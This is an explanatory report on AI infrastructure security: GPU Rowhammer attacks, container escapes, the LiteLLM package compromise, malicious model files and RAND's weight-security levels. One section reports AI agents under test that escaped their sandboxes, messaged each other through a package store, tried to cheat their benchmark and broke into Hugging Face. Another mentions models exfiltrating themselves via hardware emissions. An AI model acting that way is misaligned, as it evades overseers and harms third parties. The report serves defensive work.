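A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, so GPUHammer's two flips per bank would have had about a one in eight million chance of landing in the same block. GPUThor caused 14,311 flips per bank on the same model of card. The formula predicts about 12 pairs of flips sharing a block, and the team found an average of 13. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, a defence that looked almost perfect against GPUHammer failed against the stronger attack.

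The team then turned on ECC and attacked four banks of an A6000. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently mishandled. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until it was reset. Recovery in a cloud takes about 18 minutes, so a persistent attacker could keep the machine out of service 22.7% of the time.

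Both kinds of error also gave the attacker full control of the host. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, while the detected errors worked only with it off. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, which was long enough to take over an unprotected host. The team assumed a single-tenant machine, so they have not shown that the attack with ECC on can reach other customers on a shared GPU.

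Some press reports differ from the paper on these details. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* stated that the attack gained control of the host on four kinds of card with ECC turned on. The team tested with ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not let customers turn it on. CyberInsider reported a reset about every two hours, but the paper's figure is about one an hour.

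The researchers informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web reported that the company issued a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a network of computing sites for researchers, warned in an advisory that updating the driver would not fully solve the problem. It told administrators to check that both ECC and the IOMMU were on.

### Are data-centre GPUs affected?

The largest models mostly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of each other. The workstation cards above use GDDR6 instead. An 80-gigabyte GPU like the one the integrator shares would normally have HBM. None of these attacks has flipped a bit in HBM: GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30.

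This evidence is reassuring but limited. Each team tested only one older-generation model of GPU with HBM, and the GPUThor paper includes no results for newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 or B200. HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips began to fail after about 20,000 openings of a row, compared with about 12,300 for the weakest cell they found on the A6000. Newer types of HBM have error correction inside the memory chip, which can repair single flips but also hide them from researchers. In a 2025 notice, NVIDIA suggested that several generations, up to Blackwell, might be affected.

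Some data-centre GPUs use GDDR6 memory instead of HBM, including NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40. GPUThor caused no bit flips on those three, perhaps because their memory has better defences or because they need a different attack.

The integrator should worry more about the copy of the assistant on a server in the hospital's basement. A small site might well use a workstation card like the A6000. Having only one tenant would not make the server safe, because any program with ordinary GPU access could try to take over the machine, including one that arrived in a compromised software update.

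### Escapes from a container

Faults in the software that separates tenants can have the same result without any damaged memory. Many providers separate customers with containers, which isolate programs that share one operating system. On machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives each container access to the GPU. The toolkit runs with extensive rights on the host, so a bug in it can let a tenant escape its container.

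The security company Wiz found two such mistakes. In September 2024 it reported a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container reach the host's entire file system. NVIDIA rated it 9.0 out of 10 for severity and released a patch 25 days after the report. The patch was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025. Wiz demonstrated a different container escape, CVE-2025-23266, at a hacking contest in May 2025. NVIDIA rated this one 9.0 too and fixed it on 15 July.

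An attacker who escapes isolation has roughly the same powers as the provider's administrator, including access to other customers' models and data. If the integrator had paid for confidential computing, the attacker should not have been able to read its memory, but could still have shut the assistant down.

Leftover data can also break isolation between tenants. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which Lin and colleagues cite, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf reconstructed a language model's answers from data left in a GPU's local memory. Their attack worked on some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not on NVIDIA's. ETSI doesn't require providers to clear GPU memory between tenants, so a provider with affected GPUs could have complied and still leaked patients' records.

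### Who can fix a fault, and who can notice it

| Fault | Promise broken above it | Assumption that failed | Who can fix it | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | The running model matches the signed file | Memory keeps what a program stores in it | Memory and GPU makers; the provider can switch on ECC | The integrator, by testing the running model |
| GPUBreach | Tenants cannot read each other's data or control the host | Page tables stay intact, and the driver can trust data from the GPU | NVIDIA, in the driver; the provider can switch on ECC | Probably nobody while ECC is off |
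| GDDRHammer and GeForge | GPU programs cannot reach the host's memory | Page tables stay intact, and someone has switched on the IOMMU | The provider, by changing two settings | The provider, by checking those settings |
| GPUThor | ECC repairs or stops every memory error | Flips in one block are rare, and a detected error stops the GPU at once | Memory and GPU makers, mostly in new hardware | The provider, from error counts and resets |
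| Container Toolkit flaws | A tenant's programs stay in their container | The toolkit handles a hostile container safely | NVIDIA writes the patch and the provider installs it | The provider, by checking the installed version |

The integrator made the promise to the hospital, but it cannot repair any of these faults and has no contract with NVIDIA or the maker of the memory chips. Attestation would not have helped much, because Rowhammer corrupts memory after the start-up measurements.

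### The cost of each defence

Switching on ECC is the obvious first step. It uses about 6% of the card's memory, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and GPUHammer measured a slowdown of 3–10% on AI workloads. ECC is still worth using after GPUThor, which took about a minute to prepare and carry out an attack on an A6000's page tables with ECC off, but four days to prepare one with ECC on.

The provider should also switch on the IOMMU. It blocks the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks on the host, and the version of GPUThor that relies on detected errors. GPUBreach and GPUThor's silent error bypassed the IOMMU, so it complements ECC but doesn't replace it.

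Separating tenants physically protects their data better. NVIDIA's hardware partitioning gives each customer different memory channels, and its confidential computing gives a whole GPU to one customer. According to Lin and colleagues, both arrangements keep tenants out of the same memory bank, which prevents the kind of tampering that GPUHammer demonstrated. However, the provider can fit fewer customers on each GPU, and partitioning is mainly available on expensive server GPUs. ETSI's platform specification doesn't rule out time-sharing, so the integrator's contract should rule it out for cards with GDDR6.

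NVIDIA's tools count the errors that ECC repairs, and ordinary users can read the count, so the integrator could easily watch for a sudden rise without the provider's help. But GPUThor found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. It also records a silent error as a successful repair. The integrator therefore has good reason to investigate an unusual count, but can't rely on a normal one to rule out faults.

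The integrator can also test the running model, either by asking the assistant a few fixed questions every hour and comparing the answers with saved ones, or by calculating a checksum of the weights in GPU memory. Either test would probably catch a bit flip like GPUHammer's. A checksum would miss a change to the program code, and fixed questions might miss a jailbreak. An attacker who controlled all of the GPU's memory could interfere with both tests.

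A lasting repair requires better hardware. Stronger error correction would handle more bit flips per block, but would take up more memory and bandwidth. Newer memory standards include refresh management, which gives the chip extra time to refresh rows during heavy use. However, *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can use this feature to build side-channel attacks on GPUs. Researchers have also proposed counting how often a program opens each row, but nobody has established how much this would slow a GPU down.

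None of these improvements would protect cards already in use. For a machine with an affected GPU, the integrator's contract should require ECC and the IOMMU to stay on, and should set a deadline for installing patches to the container software. For the basement server, the integrator can check the settings itself and block other programs from using the GPU.

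## Compromised software, model files and agents that cross layers

Blocking other programs from the GPU does not help if hostile code arrives inside the assistant. The integrator writes only a small part of the assistant's software and downloads the rest, mostly from public collections where companies and volunteers share their work. An attacker who adds hostile code to one popular package can reach everyone who installs it.

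### How much software an AI system depends on

A program's direct dependencies are the packages its developers chose to use. Those packages need other packages, which are the program's transitive dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus counted both for 48 open-source projects that together could run an AI service, from collecting data to answering users. They used a language model to suggest candidates for each job and kept only those with documented use in production. They sort the software by the stage at which people use it, so their layers differ from ETSI's:

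| Layer | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Collects, cleans and labels data, and builds searchable indexes | Label Studio |
| Model training | Trains, fine-tunes and evaluates models | PyTorch |
| Model inference | Runs the model and connects it to prompts, documents and tools | vLLM |
| Cross-cutting substrate | Packages, deploys and monitors the software in the other layers | Kubernetes |

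The 48 projects name 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing indirect dependencies as well leads to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the other packages about 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. Developers who choose these projects therefore also bring in nearly four lines of code they did not select for every line in the projects themselves. The cross-cutting substrate accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines, and a compromise there can affect training and live use at once.

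No single program runs all of this code, and the hospital's assistant would need fewer projects because the integrator doesn't train a model from scratch. But the count leaves out GPU drivers and the transitive dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

Some dependencies are not in any list. Suppose the assistant finds relevant records with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that a search index can compare. If the integrator updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the assistant may retrieve the wrong passages without any error message. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest labelling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt and index that produced it, so that engineers can trace a decline in quality to the change that caused it.

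### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to many AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud account keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

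The LiteLLM compromise probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. According to Datadog Security Labs, a group called TeamPCP had already attacked Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm and the security firm Checkmarx. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a telephony package. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one project's developers to get into the next project.

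PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in the 2 hours 32 minutes that PyPI says the versions were available. So about 46% of installations used whatever version was newest, in line with PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. Most of the rest presumably came from users who had pinned an older version, meaning they had told the installer exactly which one to use.

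LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count, because people would normally install all versions combined only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes. The times in *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, NHS Digital's alert for the English health service, imply almost three hours. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, may be affected. An integrator checking its records should use this longest period.

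PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch (2026), the firm that sent it, found that the owner's account had closed a public warning on the code-hosting site GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Anyone who checked only LiteLLM's own page would have seen the warning marked as closed. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts too.

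Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed some of those customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

If the hospital's integrator had installed one of these versions, confidential computing would not have helped, because the malicious code would have run inside the protected memory as part of the assistant. Attestation would also have missed the malicious code if the integrator had built its software that afternoon, because it would have calculated its reference values from the infected build. The measurements would have matched, and the key server would have released the key to the model's weights. The thieves could also have used a stolen cloud key to control the rented machines, or a stolen database password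 to read patient records.

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions would have prevented this. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it does so. PyPI recommends a lockfile that includes a hash of each package, and a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined both LiteLLM and telnyx within four hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have been enough. But a three-day cooldown would also delay urgent fixes past the 48 hours that ETSI gives as an example for fixing critical flaws in third-party components. The integrator therefore needs an exception for security updates, which some update tools already make by default.

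The accounts also differ on how the attackers released the malicious versions. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack in which a compromised build system produces malicious software with a valid signature, and say this happened at LiteLLM. LiteLLM's initial evidence suggests that the attackers instead bypassed its build system and uploaded the packages directly.

This difference affects what users should check. If LiteLLM is right, a signed record of which releases came from its normal build process would have exposed the false ones. PyPI offers such records through Trusted Publishers, which also replaces long-lived upload passwords with short-lived ones. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers, separated the stages of its release process and begun signing its container images. It also compared its earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with their source code and found no tampering.

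### Flaws in the software that serves the model

Serving software loads a model into the GPU and passes it requests from applications. Anyone who takes control of this software can read the doctors' questions, change the answers or copy the weights. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that people often connect vLLM, Ollama and similar programs directly to untrusted networks, and that many of them are individuals or small teams with little security expertise. If the software doesn't require a login, a stranger can use the expensive GPUs for free, steal the model or tamper with it.

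A login does not protect a server against every flaw. In August 2025 Wiz disclosed a chain of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which can serve models built with several frameworks. One flaw revealed the name of an internal area of memory, and others let an outsider use that name to take over the server without an account. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

Installing a fix requires knowing which version is running, and that can be hard to determine. Yang and colleagues explain that AI projects often use build numbers, development labels or simply "latest" instead of ordinary version numbers. Scanners that expect ordinary version numbers may miss a vulnerable program or raise a false alarm. The integrator should record the exact build it installed and keep the serving software on a private network that only the assistant can reach.

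It should also settle who installs the fixes. The integrator is the obvious choice if it installed Triton itself, but if a cloud provider offers model serving as a managed service, the provider controls the software. The two could easily disagree about whether serving software is part of the platform, just as they could about deep learning frameworks.

### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but many older ones can also contain programs. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and runs a program of their choice.

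In February 2024, researchers reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this case alongside a later study that found ways to run remote code throughout the software that loads models. Hashes and signatures would not have protected users from those models, because each file was exactly what its publisher had uploaded.

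The safetensors format removes this route. A safetensors file contains a short header, which lists the name, type and size of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, and has no place for instructions. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's own loader also blocks most pickled content other than weights unless the user overrides the setting.

A model in a safe file format can still have a backdoor in its weights. It may also come with custom Python code, which the loading program runs if the user allows it. The integrator should refuse such code, or read it and pin the version it has read. If the integrator needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

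### Where developers report problems

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched about 2.2 million posts on GitHub and Hugging Face for security problems. Only about 1% contained terms such as "vulnerability", but a trained classifier identified 312,868 posts, or 14%, as security-related. That figure is an estimate, and the classifier was tested on only 100 posts.

The explicit terms appeared in 1.2% of the GitHub posts and 0.12% of those on Hugging Face. Developers therefore seem to discuss security mainly alongside code, although people on Hugging Face may describe the same problems in other words. Nguyen and colleagues identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution in 753 of the posts. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Problems with models and data often had no concrete fix.

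Public discussions can give earlier warning than official databases, where a flaw may take up to 392 days to appear. When attackers hid cryptocurrency-mining software in Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, users noticed that the published package did not match its source code. They worked out what had happened in a public thread with more than 150 interactions. The closed warning about LiteLLM shows that attackers can also interfere with such threads, so the integrator should follow alerts from PyPI and national agencies as well.

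### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where the hospital's integrator might have found its model. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

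OpenAI assumed that the agents were isolated. Each ran in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The agents' isolation therefore depended on the store, which was not designed to contain a skilled attacker. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used the store to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

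Once outside, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public. They also uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run their code. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
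| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that the store is compromised, rebuilds it and reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
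| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies connect the incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part |

The main failure in May and June was in the response. OpenAI had several warnings, but the leaders handling incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff also received an alert in June and let the test continue.

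Accounts of what the agents wanted differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes them as searching for the answers to its test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on any task, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. If that account is right, keeping the answers secret would not have removed the agents' motive.

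Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's announcement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, so what is known about the earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, although they did not breach Modal's own isolation. They used another company's customer account to store stolen credentials and tools. JFrog later released a version of Artifactory that fixed eight flaws whose discovery was credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Other firms running the same software had therefore probably been vulnerable too.

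Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and found the company's published software clean. One of the agents did change a private source repository and set off its automatic build process, but the change never reached a release.

Hugging Face closed the two routes by which the dataset had run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead. They advise having such a model ready before an incident, which would suit a hospital that cannot send its logs to outsiders.

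OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and shut down the research model. It now runs risky model code in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

### What the standards would have required

The next table applies ETSI's two standards to each case, supposing that the firms concerned had chosen to follow them.

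| Failure | Standard that covers the component | Would it have required the missing protection? | Who had to tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Model and system standard, through the integrator that uses it | Partly; the integrator must authenticate its software and control versions, but ETSI names no method | LiteLLM has no clear role; the integrator must follow its own incident plan |
| Serving software | Either standard, depending on who supplies it | Authenticated access, yes on a platform; protection against an unknown flaw, no | Developers notify operators of updates, and operators pass them to end-users |
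| Malicious model file | Model and system standard | Probably not; it requires hashes and tests, not a safe format | The publisher, which may be the attacker |
| OpenAI's agents | Model and system standard, with OpenAI as developer and operator | Limits on access to other systems, yes; limits that withstand the agents, unclear | Operators and end-users of the model, but not Hugging Face |

Following ETSI's rule on re-running evaluations could even cause harm in the third case, because loading a malicious pickle file to evaluate it runs the attacker's code. Engineers have to use a safe format or scan the file before loading it.

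The Hugging Face case shows a different gap. ETSI's handover provisions require warnings only down the supply chain. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's model, so the provisions would not have required OpenAI to warn it when agents first reached the internet in May. It is also debatable whether a standard written mainly for systems in use covers a research model that its developer never planned to release.

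ETSI's platform specification would have helped little, because the isolated environments it requires are meant to protect models and their data from attackers. OpenAI needed to protect everyone else from the model. Monitoring, which the specification recommends but does not require, might have revealed the agents sooner.

### When many suppliers share one dependency

A hospital might keep a second integrator on standby in case the first fails. If both use LiteLLM, download models from Hugging Face and install updates on the same day, one attack could disable or expose both. The backup would still help if the first integrator went bankrupt, but the hospital could not treat the two as independent barriers against such an attack.

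Competitors can share a supplier without knowing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all bought data from Mercor, so a breach there could have exposed all three, however well each protected its own network. Many firms also build both their training and serving software on NVIDIA's ready-made container images, so a fault in one image could spread to everything built from it.

Popular software still has an advantage, because its many users can spot a compromise quickly. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in a few hours, while a compromised package with few users might go unnoticed for months. Replacing LiteLLM with an obscure alternative just to be different could therefore make the hospital less safe. It is often better to keep the popular package and reduce the risk that everyone fails at once. The two integrators could pin their versions, keep local copies of the packages and models they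 have tested, and update on different days. Each part of the assistant should also have only the credentials it needs, so that a stolen key opens one system instead of all of them.

The hospital can look for shared dependencies by asking each integrator for a bill of materials and comparing the two. These should include transitive dependencies, since LiteLLM reached some users only because another package depended on it. During an attack, the hospital could then identify within minutes which suppliers to call.

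Lists are much less complete for data and models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset, because no software connected them to it.

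## Protecting model weights with one standard for every layer

ETSI and most other standards bodies write rules for one layer at a time and leave the buyer to fit the layers together. The alternative is to pick one asset and set rules for everything around it, from the walls of the data centre to the code on the GPU. So far, security specialists have mainly tried this for the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

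*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains why it focuses on weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), with nobody monitoring its use. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets because they take up terabytes and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer could memorise a model's design and leave with it.

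RAND left out models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy of a file anyone can download achieves nothing. In the hospital's case, this excludes the original open-weight model but not the integrator's fine-tuned version.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then chose measures to stop each class and grouped them into security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

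| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login; access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; external security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 20 people able to copy the weights; two people to approve sensitive code | 2 |
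| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; about 100 security staff | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards | 8 |

An independent layer should hold even if every other layer fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. This is sensible because a single cause, such as a stolen password, can defeat two layers at once. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, strong encryption is little help if a forgotten second copy of the weights sits on a less secure server.

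The levels summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5: some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to be "at SL3" is giving its own assessment.

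### Turning the top level into a standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, government specialists and data-centre firms. The group wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

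The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation and use a state's infrastructure. It mainly considers a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for that work than for serving customers. The draft also covers research secrets, training data and model outputs, and aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to that threat yet.

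Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one calls for pairs of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", the hardened area that holds the protected network. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

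An overlay doesn't have to be this strict. NIST (2026) is drafting its own overlays for AI systems, and its outline for predictive AI assumes that a security failure would have only a "moderate" impact.

### From the chip to the front door

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers cannot type commands into it. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined machines.

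The accelerators have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server they are plugged into. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator first blocks the server's access to the relevant memory and only then decrypts the data. It encrypts the results before letting the server back in. This is much stricter than ETSI's platform specification:

| Subject | SL5 draft | ETSI platform specification |
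|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Required of every accelerator in an enclave | Optional |
| Access to accelerator memory by the host | Blocked by the accelerator itself | Isolation required, but not necessarily from administrators |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted | No equivalent requirement |
| Physical attacks on the chip | Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Debug ports disabled and physical access controlled |
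| Outgoing data | A limit enforced by hardware | Traffic monitoring, as a recommendation |

The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielded racks around the enclave's machines must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power ten-billion-fold. One reason is that an advanced model might learn to send messages through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

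Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the lab screens them again every 13 to 18 months. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be at the highest level.

Suppliers must pass the lab's security requirements on to their own subcontractors, and the lab should examine its supply chain as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The lab tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned code. Network traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's product doesn't expose the traffic.

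### How a bandwidth limit bounds theft

The limit on outgoing data is unusual because it doesn't depend on knowing how an attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The trusted computing base is therefore small, consisting of the device that enforces the limit and whatever blocks other ways out.

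The SL5 draft leaves the figure to each lab, but RAND suggested two. Its SL5 benchmark allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network. For SL4, it gave the example of 5% of the weights' size per year. For the size of the model, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3,600 gigabytes. The time a thief needs is then:

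months = size of the weights / (compression × monthly limit)

| Compression by the thief | Data to send out | Time at 50 GB a month | Time at 5% a year (15 GB a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 GB | 6 years | 20 years |
| 16 times | 225 GB | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 36 GB | About 22 days | 2.4 months |

Thieves can compress a model much further than its owner would, because they can repair the stolen copy later with extra training. Brown and colleagues cut a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they cut a model of 7 billion weights to 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it got far less retraining.

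The evidence that a thief could compress the weights 100-fold is weaker. It rests largely on how closely the team could reconstruct the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, whose performance they didn't fully test. Defenders should probably still plan for it, since compression methods are likely to improve. The limit would have to be 0.6 gigabytes a month to hold off such a thief for five years.

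The table also shows that, oddly, RAND's SL4 example is stricter than its SL5 limit for any model smaller than 12,000 gigabytes. The two are not quite comparable, because the SL4 limit covers continuous connections while the SL5 limit also counts disks and paper. Since SL5 includes every SL4 measure, a lab at SL5 should arguably apply both limits.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. Brown and colleagues assume that hidden data can make up at most a tenth of normal-looking output, which would multiply each time by ten. But a defender can count on the longer times only if traffic inspection works, and a hard limit is meant to work even when inspection fails.

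The limit applies to the lab as well. At 50 gigabytes a month, sending its own uncompressed model to another site would also take six years, so under the draft, staff carry large transfers on encrypted disks. A disk can hold the whole model, so the security of the weights during these transfers depends on encryption and on the people who handle the disk.

A popular public service could not work under such a limit. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users a day who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to about 3,000 gigabytes a day, almost the size of the model. The draft's network is for internal work, where the lab can save bandwidth by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only a summary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another arrangement, in which the strongest model answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the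 full text. For public services, RAND proposed sealed hardware that would hold the weights and could never output them, but in 2024 it knew of no working example.

RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits more than about most measures. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The calculation suggests that both could be right about different systems, because a limit works well when the secret is far larger than the output and badly when the two are about the same size.

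### Authorised operations that leak data together

Even if every piece of code is signed, an attacker can still misuse it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which each operation is authorised but the sequence leaks data.

For example, suppose part of a model is a grid of four weights, with 2 and 5 in the top row and 3 and 7 in the bottom row. The accelerator normally multiplies such grids by inputs and sends results to the server. If an attacker who controls the server chooses the input (1, 0), the result is (2, 3), the first column of the weights. The input (0, 1) gives (5, 7), the second column. The attacker now has all four weights without running any unauthorised code. In normal use, the chip would have mixed these results with many others before sending anything out.

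Checking each operation separately would therefore miss the leak, just as auditing each supplier separately can miss a gap between two suppliers. The draft describes two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the lab could combine many steps into one larger program (a fused kernel) and verify that neither the program nor any sequence of such programs leaks data. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the lab's software harder to write. If both remedies failed, the bandwidth limit would still restrict the damage.

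### Missing hardware and open questions

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against composition attacks. This gap adds to Blackwell's dependence on the main processor and the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. Chip makers have to add the missing features before sending a design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them once the chips are on sale is years too late. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

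Several other questions could change the design:

- **Can a private company vet its staff well enough?** It has no access to government records, and privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts or new legislation.
- **Can anyone reliably detect malicious training data?** Outside data must wait in a separate area until it passes screening, but the draft concedes that today's best methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
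- **Are encrypted long-distance links safe against states?** If not, labs may have to carry updates between sites on disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.
- **Does self-certification mean much?** The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its facilities, although these officials work for the company that wants the approval.

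Government help could settle some of these questions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

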